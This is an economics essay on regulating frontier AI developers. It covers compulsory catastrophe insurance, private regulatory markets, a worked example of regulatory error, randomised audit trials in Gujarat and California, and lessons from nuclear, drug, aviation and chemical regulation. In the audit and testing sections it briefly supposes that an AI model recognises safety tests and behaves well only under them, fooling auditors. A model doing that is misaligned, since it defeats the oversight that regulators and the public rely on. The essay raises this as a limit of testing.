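Trout compares two possible laws. The first would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of insurance against all kinds of harm. He expects insurers to respond by excluding catastrophes wherever the law lets them, competing on price, and waiting for claims before they study the risk. He expects the largest companies to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would change very little. He prefers the second law, which would cover only a few frontier developers and only named catastrophic risks, require at least $2 billion of insurance, and ban developers from insuring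 themselves through subsidiaries.

He expects the commercial market to fail at that level. Insurers told him that they might cover a few hundred million dollars at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured, but would probably refuse to cover more than $500 million. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. The government would therefore encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't. A mutual could pay for safety research that all its members would use, which would reduce the public good problem described earlier. It could also borrow engineers from the developers, who have most of the expertise.

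A $2 billion policy is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's cash and new capital, so it would hardly change what the company has at stake. Trout accepts that insurance can do little about large developers' inability to pay for the worst disasters. The gain would have to come from the insurer's inspectors, the conditions it attaches to cover, and the shared research. Insurers need some idea of the risk to do these things well. Trout finds that insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, because they knew what they were worried about, but that they were completely unprepared for the attacks of September 2001.

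Courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping standards low. Trout therefore thinks compulsory insurance works better with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

### Private regulators for hire

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2026) proposes that private regulators sell regulation to companies. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every company in the industry would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would write the detailed rules, monitor their customers and punish violations. They would compete to do this more cheaply or with better technology, and the government would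 audit them. Ball's scheme, described earlier, is similar but lets developers choose whether to join.

Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists to work out how to measure and control it. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to do the specialists' work, while industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to choose the goals. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would buy regulation under their proposal.

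Companies may seek out a lenient regulator. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled how the government could pay regulators to stay strict. Regulators choose between good testing, which costs them 1 unit per company, and poor testing, which is free but catches no unsafe companies. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide whether to develop AI safely. If good testing catches enough unsafe companies, companies develop AI safely whenever they face a regulator that uses it.

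Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch leads them to stop investing in good tests, and companies then go back to taking risks. Companies that face a good regulator behave safely, so it catches nobody, earns no bounties and loses the 1 unit it spent on good tests, while a poor regulator breaks even. A flat fee also fails, because a poor regulator collects the same fee at lower cost. Bova and colleagues propose paying regulators a fee unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour. A good regulator then earns the fee minus 1. A poor one faces unsafe companies, misses them and earns nothing, so any fee above 1 makes good testing worthwhile.

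This requires the government to discover what the private regulator missed, so it still needs its own experts. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the market as an addition to public monitoring. With a rare catastrophe, the government may discover the mistake too late, which is also a weakness of Ball's scheme.

A good regulator can also slow companies down when the risk is too small to justify it. Suppose that skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast. The payoffs in the model imply that companies do better as a group by being safe when the risk of disaster is above 33 percent, but that without a regulator they settle on safe behaviour only when the risk is above 78 percent. Strict regulation helps them when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent and holds them back when it is lower. These thresholds are high because the payoffs include only the companies' own profits.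 Including harm to the public would justify strict regulation at a much lower risk.

### How wrong a regulator can be

All these instruments require officials to estimate something, and the $50 billion example shows roughly how accurate they must be. In that example, society's total expected cost is $1,161 million without a rule. The ideal mandate is $391 million, and a mandate of up to about three times that amount is still better than no rule.

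A regulator may also demand the wrong kind of work. Suppose that the mandated $391 million replaces the developer's own safety work, and that only a share *k* of it does any good. The rule still beats the status quo if

$$391 + 5{,}000\,e^{-3.91k} < 1{,}161$$

which is true when *k* is above 48 percent. At 30 percent, the mandate actually increases the danger, from a 2 percent chance of the accident to 3.1 percent, because paperwork has displaced useful work. A developer with engineers to spare would top up its own safety work enough to keep the risk at 2 percent, but it would then be paying for both.

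The regulator could also overestimate the harm. If the accident would really do less than about $4 billion of damage, the $391 million mandate costs more than it saves. This assumes that the developer knows the true harm and bears a tenth of it, so it would spend nothing on safety without a rule. If the developer bears so little of a large accident only because it owns just $5 billion, it would still spend $161 million on safety whenever the damage would exceed $5 billion. The mandate would then add less, and it would cost more than it saves if the harm were below about $12.8 billion. Overestimating the probability has the same effect. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm and the accident would do the full $50 billion of damage, the mandate costs more than it saves when the initial chance of an accident is below 0.8 percent instead of 10 percent.

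The ideal mandate gains $670 million, so it is worthwhile only if delay and enforcement together cost no more than that. If the rule delayed the model by six weeks, the break-even cost would be about $16 million a day. Customers could use an older model in the meantime, so the cost of delay would be only the value of the new model's improvement over the older one.

How much room for error there is depends most of all on how much of the harm the developer already bears:

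| | Developer bears a tenth | Developer bears half |
|---|---|---|
| Largest mandate that still helps | $1,161m | $481m |
| Share of the mandated $391m that must be effective | 48% | 93% |
| Harm below which the $391m mandate loses | $4bn | $20bn |
| Most that delay and enforcement may cost | $670m | $31m |

In the right-hand column, the regulator needs to be nearly perfect. A larger accident would leave it more room for error, as in the earlier $500 billion version of the example.

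The margins for error also shrink when several mistakes occur at once. Suppose that the regulator demands $782 million of work, twice the ideal amount, that only half of the work is effective, and that the delay costs $300 million. With any one of these errors alone, society would still be better off than without a rule. Together, they bring the total cost to $1,182 million, $21 million more than without a rule.

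The formula for risk makes large mandates look fairly harmless, because every extra million removes 1 percent of the remaining risk. If safety work stopped helping at some point, or if it also taught developers how to build more dangerous models, the regulator would have less room for error. The example also has only one developer, which stays in the market and doesn't speed up in response to a floor, whereas the racing developers in Gan's model do speed up.

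## Randomised trials of inspections and audits

The models in the previous sections rely on assumptions about how companies respond to a rule and how well officials enforce it. Field trials can measure both, but those run so far have been in industries other than AI.

Measuring the effect of an inspection is hard because inspectors tend to visit the companies they expect to have problems. In an invented example, inspected factories average nine injuries a year and uninspected ones average four. If the inspected factories would have averaged ten without a visit, each visit prevented one injury on average, but comparing the two groups would make inspections look harmful. Inspections can also look more effective than they are. If inspectors visit factories that have just had an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better whether or not they come.

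According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which concerns the US workplace safety regulator, even matched comparisons can be highly inaccurate. For example, two factories may look alike on paper, but an inspector may have visited one of them because of a tip that no dataset contains. If a lottery decides which factories inspectors visit, the chosen factories differ from the rest only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

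### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs (payments for injured workers' treatment and lost wages). The researchers found no effect on the firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

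A fall of 9 percent is not easy to detect, even with this many workplaces. If each workplace had two injuries a year, each group would have about 800 injuries in a year, and chance alone would often make the totals differ by 5 percent and occasionally by 10. Similarly, the finding of "no detectable job loss" doesn't rule out a small loss.

Levine also told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, an estimate that extends a result from one state's random inspections to many other workplaces. If it is even roughly right, employers had been missing precautions that would have paid for themselves. Unlike Pigou's railway, they were apparently overlooking their own losses, so an inspector who points out a hazard may do some good even without a fine. Because the uninspected workplaces had to obey the same safety laws, the study measures the value of an inspection, not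 the value of the laws.

### More inspections in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test whether more inspections would make factories cleaner. They randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections. According to a project summary of the same title by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, each plant in the treatment group would get one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. This more than doubled the number of inspections, and officials could not choose where the extra ones went.

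The plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more often. Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. When officials chose which plants to inspect, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The researchers used the trial's results to model how the regulator picks plants and how plants respond. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

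The threefold difference depends on the model's assumptions, because the trial did not randomly assign some plants to officials' discretion and others to a lottery. It is still useful evidence about the public choice argument that officials will pursue their own aims. J-PAL cites that risk as a reason to limit discretion, but officials in Gujarat seem to have used theirs largely to target the worst polluters, despite having poor information about how much each plant polluted.

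### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors needed qualified staff, had to renew their certification every two years, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. They could lose their certification for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

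Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions to the new system. A lottery assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

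The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors had reported 73 percent of plants as just under the limit, where a report is unlikely to attract attention, but the engineers found only 19 percent in that range.

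The new system made the reports much more truthful. The table gives the main results, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Old system | Effect of the new system | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 23 points fewer | 16 to 31 fewer |
| Average pollution, in standard deviations | 0.08 | 0.21 lower | 0.02 to 0.41 lower |
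| Readings truly within the limit at the end | 57% | 2.7 points more | 2.6 fewer to 8.0 more |

(A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.)

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when the plant wasn't paying them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

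The evidence that pollution fell is weaker. The estimate relies partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator rarely imposed harsh penalties on plants slightly over the limit, so they had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10 percent of the time when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, compared with more than 70 percent of the time when a plant polluted at more than ten times the limit.

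Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant. The cost figure leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution, but those costs would have to exceed $6,000 per plant for the reform to fail the Kaldor-Hicks test.

Gujarat already required audits, so this trial compared a government failure with a repaired version, not regulation with an unregulated market. The court that designed the original scheme had anticipated conflicts of interest but still let plants choose and pay their auditors. The regulator knew that the reports were unreliable and mostly ignored them. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking in January 2015. Governments can correct their own mistakes, but this correction took almost 19 years and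 needed a trial.

### Applying the results to AI audits

The results in Gujarat suggest that qualifications and rotation don't make auditors independent while their income depends on the company they audit. The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform for the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, or for those under the White House Accord, would be for a public body to choose each auditor and pay them with money collected from all developers.

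Assigning auditors by lottery works best when there are many of them, though. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and far fewer organisations could competently audit a frontier developer. An AI auditor would also need months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for such complex work. They also expect auditors to care more about their reputations when there are only a few of them, but note that in recent American history this hasn't been enough without public oversight.

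Repeating some of the auditor's work also matters. A flat fee alone fails in the model by Bova and colleagues. Auditors in Gujarat's new system received a flat fee in the first year, but they knew that engineers might repeat their readings, and they reported more pollution from the start. Reported pollution rose by another 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses for accuracy began. All the auditors in the new system got the bonuses at the same time, so something else might have caused this rise.

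The trial can't show which of the reform's parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can simply keep the extra money, and an auditor who faces checks but depends on the company for repeat work still gains from being lenient. A legislature that adopted only random assignment, for example, couldn't count on getting Gujarat's results.

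An audit also needs consequences. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial, so a bad report was a real threat. For a frontier developer, a comparable threat would be an order not to release a model. If a bad audit is only published, the developer will respond only as far as it fears lawsuits or the reaction of customers and investors.

The inspection trial's application to AI is less obvious, because a regulator could visit every frontier developer and would mostly be choosing which models, records and risks to examine. The results favour letting inspectors follow their suspicions over giving them a fixed checklist. Some random checks would still help find problems the inspectors don't suspect.

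### Where the comparison breaks down

Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke, so their main problem was honesty. AI auditors also have a measurement problem. The trial's figures imply that auditors reported about 35 percent of the readings that were over the limit under the old system, and about 86 percent under the new one. Suppose AI auditors improved by the same amount, but their tests could detect only a fifth of dangerous models (an invented figure). The share of dangerous models they reported would rise from 7 to 17 percent, so about five in six would still pass. If their tests could detect four-fifths, the share would rise from 28 to 69 percent.

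Repeating a test doesn't show whether the test works. The engineers in Gujarat used the same methods as the auditors, so they could catch an auditor who had made up a number but not a meter that always read too low. Likewise, if a model behaves well because it recognises a safety test, a second team running the same test will also be fooled.

Bonuses for accuracy could even do harm when the auditor has to make a judgement. Two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safety argument is convincing, whereas honest engineers measuring the same chimney will get similar readings. If the experts' pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to write what the other was likely to think, and an auditor with an unusual but correct worry would lose money by reporting it.

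None of these trials involved companies racing to build a new technology, and nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people play such a race under different regulations. The closest is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people played an online game in pairs. The researchers varied only the player's own risk of losing everything after winning by unsafe means. Contrary to their prediction, players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent. Players took more risks after their rival had done so and when they were behind. These patterns fit the race models, but the researchers found them only after their planned tests had failed, so they need confirming in a new experiment.

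Catastrophes are also so rare that an AI regulator may never learn whether an auditor's warning was right. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that could help, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. A government could have a known flaw planted in a model and check whether the auditors find it. This would test the auditors' skill as well as their honesty, but only on flaws that people already know how to create.

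## Safety regulation in other industries, looked back on

Trials can measure the effect of an extra inspection or a better-paid auditor. To find out whether whole safety laws do more good than harm, economists study industries that have been subject to them for decades and estimate what would have happened without them. The broadest of these studies have conflicting findings.

### Winston's survey of American policies

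Winston (2006), in *Government Failure versus Market Failure*, reviewed decades of published research on US policies for correcting market failures. He asked whether each policy addressed a serious problem, improved matters, and did so as efficiently as possible. Few policies passed all three tests. He estimated that government failure costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but most of the yearly losses he gives in dollars come from farm subsidies, tariffs, and badly priced roads and airports, which have little to do with safety.

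Some of his safety examples are still damning. Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, spent 95 percent of its money on projects that removed only 0.5 percent of the cancer risk at its sites, and the median cost of saving a life was $388 million. Enforcement by the federal workplace safety agency prevented only 2 to 3 percent of injuries. The 9 percent fall in the Californian trial is compatible with this because it applied only to the workplaces that inspectors visited. After the government required seat belts and padded dashboards in the late 1960s, drivers took more risks, and the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1975 that this cancelled the whole benefit. Later researchers disputed the size of the effect, but few doubted that it existed. Developers in Gan's race model behave similarly when they speed up under a safety floor.

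Compulsory insurance did better. American employers must insure their workers against injury, and their premiums depend on their accident record. Winston cites an estimate that job fatality rates would be up to a third higher without this system. This gives some support to requiring AI developers to buy insurance, but workplace injuries are common enough for insurers to tell careful employers from careless ones, and AI accidents may not be.

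Winston accepts that pollution and other externalities justify government action, but he objects that governments usually order companies to install a particular technology or meet a fixed limit. This often produces what he calls an "expensive success", a policy whose benefits exceed its costs but that costs more than necessary. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, they met the same pollution limit at 25 to 34 percent lower cost.

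Winston counts even expensive successes as government failures, because a better policy was possible. Demsetz's objection to ideal comparisons applies here unless a real legislature might have passed the better policy, and legislatures sometimes did, as with sulphur trading. Winston also found no measurements of some of the most important benefits, such as keeping harmful drugs off the market, so his criticism of those policies rests mostly on their costs. He concedes that academics may be biased towards criticising government, but thinks economists are too argumentative to leave a good counterexample unpublished. According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a later Winston book again found that pollution policies cost too much for what they achieve.

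### The Clean Air Act

In 1990 Congress ordered the EPA to assess the costs and benefits of the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. EPA's *Retrospective Study* used computer models to compare the years from 1970 to 1990 with a scenario in which governments had introduced none of the controls. It estimated that without them, another 205,000 Americans would have died early by 1990. The environmental campaign group EDF reports that the study put the net benefits at nearly $22 trillion, with benefits 40 times the costs.

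A second study, EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* (2011), forecast the effects of the amendments that Congress passed in 1990. It projected almost $2 trillion in benefits in 2020, against $65 billion in costs. About 85 percent of the benefits would come from preventing over 230,000 early deaths that year. That is about $7.4 million per death prevented, so the result depends heavily on the link between pollution and mortality and on the value assigned to a life.

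An obvious weakness of these studies is that the EPA assessed its own work against its own estimate of what would otherwise have happened. Winston ignored most government studies because they can be biased and often escape independent review, though the law required a panel of outside experts to review this one. Indur Goklany argued in 1999 that American air was already getting cleaner before 1970, as households gave up coal and cities passed their own laws. But even if half of the improvement would have happened anyway and the estimate of deaths prevented was twice the true number, the benefits from 1970 to 1990 would still be about ten times the costs.

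Winston thought the most reasonable estimate for air pollution rules was a small net benefit. He relied on two studies from 1990. Three years later, Harvard researchers reported that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. Winston also cites newer studies comparing counties that broke federal pollution limits, and so faced stricter rules, with counties that met them. These studies come closer to measuring cause and effect than the EPA's models do. They found fewer infant deaths and higher house prices in the strictly regulated counties, but also about $75 billion less output from polluting industries between 1972 and 1987. Some of that output probably moved to other counties, which would make both the national loss of output and the national gain in clean air smaller.

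If the EPA is even roughly right, Winston's complaint about waste matters much less for air pollution than for Superfund. A third of $65 billion is about $22 billion, or 1 percent of the forecast benefits for 2020. But some rules can cost more than they return even when the average return is high. If one rule costs $1 billion and brings $100 billion in benefits, and another costs $4 billion and brings $1 billion, together they return 20 times their cost, but the second should still be repealed.

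### Do regulators get the costs right in advance?

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared officials' cost estimates for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with the actual costs. The estimate of the total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6, although companies often complain that officials underestimate what a rule will cost.

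Total costs often came in below estimates only because companies had cut less pollution than planned, so the lower totals are weaker evidence in favor of regulation than they seem. If officials expect companies to remove 100 tons of a pollutant at $1,000 a ton, and companies remove 70 tons at that price, the total cost is 30 percent below the estimate, but so is the benefit. For EPA and workplace safety rules, officials underestimated the cost per unit of pollution control about as often as they overestimated it. They consistently overestimated it for rules that used economic incentives, partly because companies invented cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen.

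Estimates of benefits also go wrong. A Cato Institute article reports on 22 environmental rules or requirements that the research group Resources for the Future checked afterwards. Officials had overestimated the benefits by at least 25 percent in 10 cases, underestimated them in 6 and been fairly accurate in 6. A legislator therefore has no simple way to correct an official estimate of an AI rule's benefits.

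### Drug approval

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The agency can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a good one from patients. Officials have reason to fear the first error more, since the victims of a harmful drug can be identified, while nobody knows which patients would have survived with a drug that was still under review.

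The best-known example used to argue for caution is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the US market. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs are effective, in addition to proving that they are safe. But Kelsey had acted under the older law, so thalidomide isn't evidence that the added requirement was worthwhile.

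Economists measured the harm from the stricter system by comparing the United States with countries such as Britain, where patients got many of the same drugs several years earlier. Winston reports that the delays were equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases in the 1970s and 1980s, and believes they caused thousands of deaths. The comparison is a fair measure of the delay but not of its effect on health, because the countries differ in many other ways and nobody had counted the lives the FDA saved by rejecting harmful drugs.

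Under a 1992 reform, drug companies began to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. It approved 259 new drugs in the eight years from 1993, up from 170 in the previous eight. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. They compared approval times before and after the reform, but drug research was changing too, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. The extra staff seem to have helped patients a lot, but rushing to meet deadlines may have done some harm.

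The right degree of strictness also depends on the disease. A drug trial can make a useless drug look effective by luck, and the usual standard limits the chance of this to 2.5 percent. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used data on how much harm each disease does to calculate which limit would do the least expected harm to patients. In the working-paper version, the best limit for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, is 27.9 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit is stricter than 2.5 percent.

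To see why, imagine 1,000 experimental drugs, of which half work, and a trial that detects 80 percent of the good ones under the usual standard. (These figures are invented.)

| | Limit of 2.5% | Limit of 27.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drugs approved | 400 | 493 |
| Effective drugs rejected | 100 | 7 |
| Useless drugs approved | 13 | 140 |

The looser limit gives patients 93 more effective drugs and 127 more useless ones than the usual standard. It is the better choice if losing an effective drug does at least 1.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one, which is easy to believe when patients will otherwise die within months. Isakov and colleagues calculated an ideal rule, so their work has no comparison group and doesn't estimate the effect of anything the FDA did. It does show that a regulator that applies the same standard to very different risks can be too strict about some and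 too lenient about others.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the industry most like frontier AI in that one company's accident could be catastrophic and would damage all the other companies. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules and the industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

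This is only a before-and-after comparison. The companies had just watched a rival lose a reactor worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and might have become more careful without new rules. The accident record can't show whether the rules reduced the risk either. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have run for about 4,500 since without another meltdown. Even if the risk had never changed, there would have been a one in ten chance that the only meltdown happened in the first 500 reactor-years.

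After some US states deregulated electricity prices, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned more when they produced more. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. In 2014, Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the ones that weren't sold and found that safety had, if anything, improved after the sales, while output rose. An unplanned shutdown is expensive for a company that sells power at market prices, so the new owners had a financial reason to keep their reactors safe. Federal safety rules applied to both groups throughout, so the finding supports freeing prices under strict safety regulation but doesn't show what would happen if that regulation were removed.

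Safety rules made American nuclear reactors more expensive, but it is hard to say by how much. Later reactors cost several times as much as early ones after adjusting for inflation, partly because builders had to redesign half-built plants to meet new requirements. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that the cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of this. Poor management and low productivity on building sites also raised costs. Utilities had begun cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

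A rule that makes nuclear power safer can still cause deaths if it leads people to burn more coal. In 1985, the owner of two nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley shut them over safety concerns. Coal-fired plants supplied nearly all of the missing power, and air pollution rose around them. Edson Severnini compared places that got more coal smoke with places that got less, and found that babies born in the most affected places weighed less. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues used hourly data to model which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the closures cost about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Both studies give fairly strong evidence that closures caused more pollution, and the estimated harm far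 exceeds the likely benefit from lower accident risk.

Both studies concern plants that closed rather than ordinary safety standards. But a standard that makes nuclear power too expensive to compete has the same effect as a closure, and a regulator responsible only for nuclear accidents has no reason to count deaths from coal.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017. Regulators certify aircraft, license pilots and order repairs after accidents. Since 1976 NASA has also run a confidential scheme in which pilots can report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment, so the industry learns from near misses as well as crashes.

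This record has no comparison group, because no country with a large airline industry has left safety to the market. Better engines, simulators and weather forecasts would have prevented many crashes without any rules, although regulators also made airlines adopt some inventions sooner, such as the alarm that warns pilots about approaching ground. Airlines also have strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes. Even so, Nancy Rose found in 1990 that American airlines, especially smaller ones, had more accidents after less profitable years. She compared airlines with each other and over time, so some other weakness might have caused both the low profits and the accidents, but her finding fits the worry that companies economise on safety when under pressure.

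Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS forced the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing had designed the MAX in a hurry after its rival Airbus began selling a more efficient plane. It had also promised Southwest Airlines, a large customer, a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down the new software.

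The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification on its behalf. The agency commonly does this because it can't match a manufacturer's expertise. After a 2005 reform, companies rather than the FAA chose which of their employees did this work. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of those at Boeing who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in the design, and key FAA officials didn't know. The arrangement resembles the one in Gujarat, where auditors depended on the plants they inspected.

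The FAA also made a mistake after the first crash by letting the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault, but it did not ground the MAX until three days after the second crash, when most other countries already had.

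Investigators established in detail how the crashes happened, but two crashes can't show that delegation makes flying more dangerous in general. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while safety improved, and doing all the work itself might have been slower and no more accurate. The episode also weakens the case for relying on the market, because Boeing lost more than $20 billion and the prospect of such a loss had not made it careful enough. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in which employees a company may appoint.

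### Chemicals and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a voluntary programme with ten principles and over 100 management practices. Every member of the association had to adopt it, but each set its own targets and graded its own progress. The programme required no outside checks on their progress, and the association expelled no one for failing to comply.

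King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports required by federal law, weighted emissions by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of the same size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the industry's self-regulation programme, perhaps because they had more to gain from its reputation.

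The table shows how much members improved each year relative to other firms. The unit is one standard deviation of emissions after adjusting for size and sector, and the intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Members' yearly improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Members with non-members | 0.045 slower | 0.018 to 0.072 slower |
| Firms with themselves, before and after joining or leaving | 0.070 slower | 0.148 slower to 0.008 faster |

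The first comparison isn't causal, because firms chose whether to join, and those that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data don't capture. The second removes differences that stay constant over time, but it relies on the few firms that joined late or left early. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to claim that the programme made firms worse, but they are more confident that it didn't make members improve faster than non-members.

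Responsible Care may still have helped. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and non-members began cutting theirs faster after 1990, perhaps because the programme drew attention to firms that hadn't joined. If so, non-members are a poor comparison group and the study understates what the programme achieved. The study also measures only routine emissions, not accidents like the disaster that prompted the programme.

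Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. The nuclear industry's inspectorate faced the same problem and seems to have done better. King and Lenox attribute this partly to the government regulator behind it. The inspectorate twice passed its findings on a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

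### What carries over to frontier AI

Because there are only a few frontier developers, they are easier to supervise, but it is harder to tell whether the rules work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and a government could do the same at a handful of AI companies. But King and Lenox needed data on about 1,500 firms to reach a tentative conclusion. Five or six developers are too few for a similar comparison, so an AI regulator will have to judge its rules mainly by investigating individual cases, as aviation investigators do.

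Learning from failures and adjusting the rules has been the most successful method in these industries, but it works less well when technology changes fast. The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months while engineers and regulators worked on a known fault in a familiar kind of machine. A frontier AI developer may release several models in that time, and a detailed rule about one of them could be obsolete before it takes effect. Adjusting rules can also raise costs, and changing requirements during construction was one reason nuclear reactors became expensive. Near-miss reporting carries over better to AI because it doesn't depend on any particular design, and AI developers already have incidents to report.

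The difficulty of measuring AI risk is a bigger obstacle. Sulphur trading was cheap because a meter in a chimney can record emissions, which left each company free to choose the cheapest way to reduce them. No instrument measures how much catastrophic risk a model adds, so the flexible policies Winston prefers are hard to copy. The remaining options are mostly the kind of direct requirements he found wasteful.

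Weak tests are especially harmful when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a test as accurate as the drug trial in the earlier example were used to separate safe AI models from dangerous ones. Suppose also that wrongly releasing a model counts 1,000 times as much as wrongly blocking one, after allowing for how few models are dangerous. The best threshold would then block about 86 percent of safe models. With four times as much data, it would block only about 6 percent. Paying for better tests could therefore do more for both safety and innovation than arguing about how strict the regulator should be, provided that models don't behave differently when they recognise a test.

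The nuclear closures led to more coal being burned, and a strict AI rule would do similar harm if it drove customers to a less careful developer abroad. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can estimate how many people coal kills each year, while the relative danger of two developers' models is a matter of judgement.

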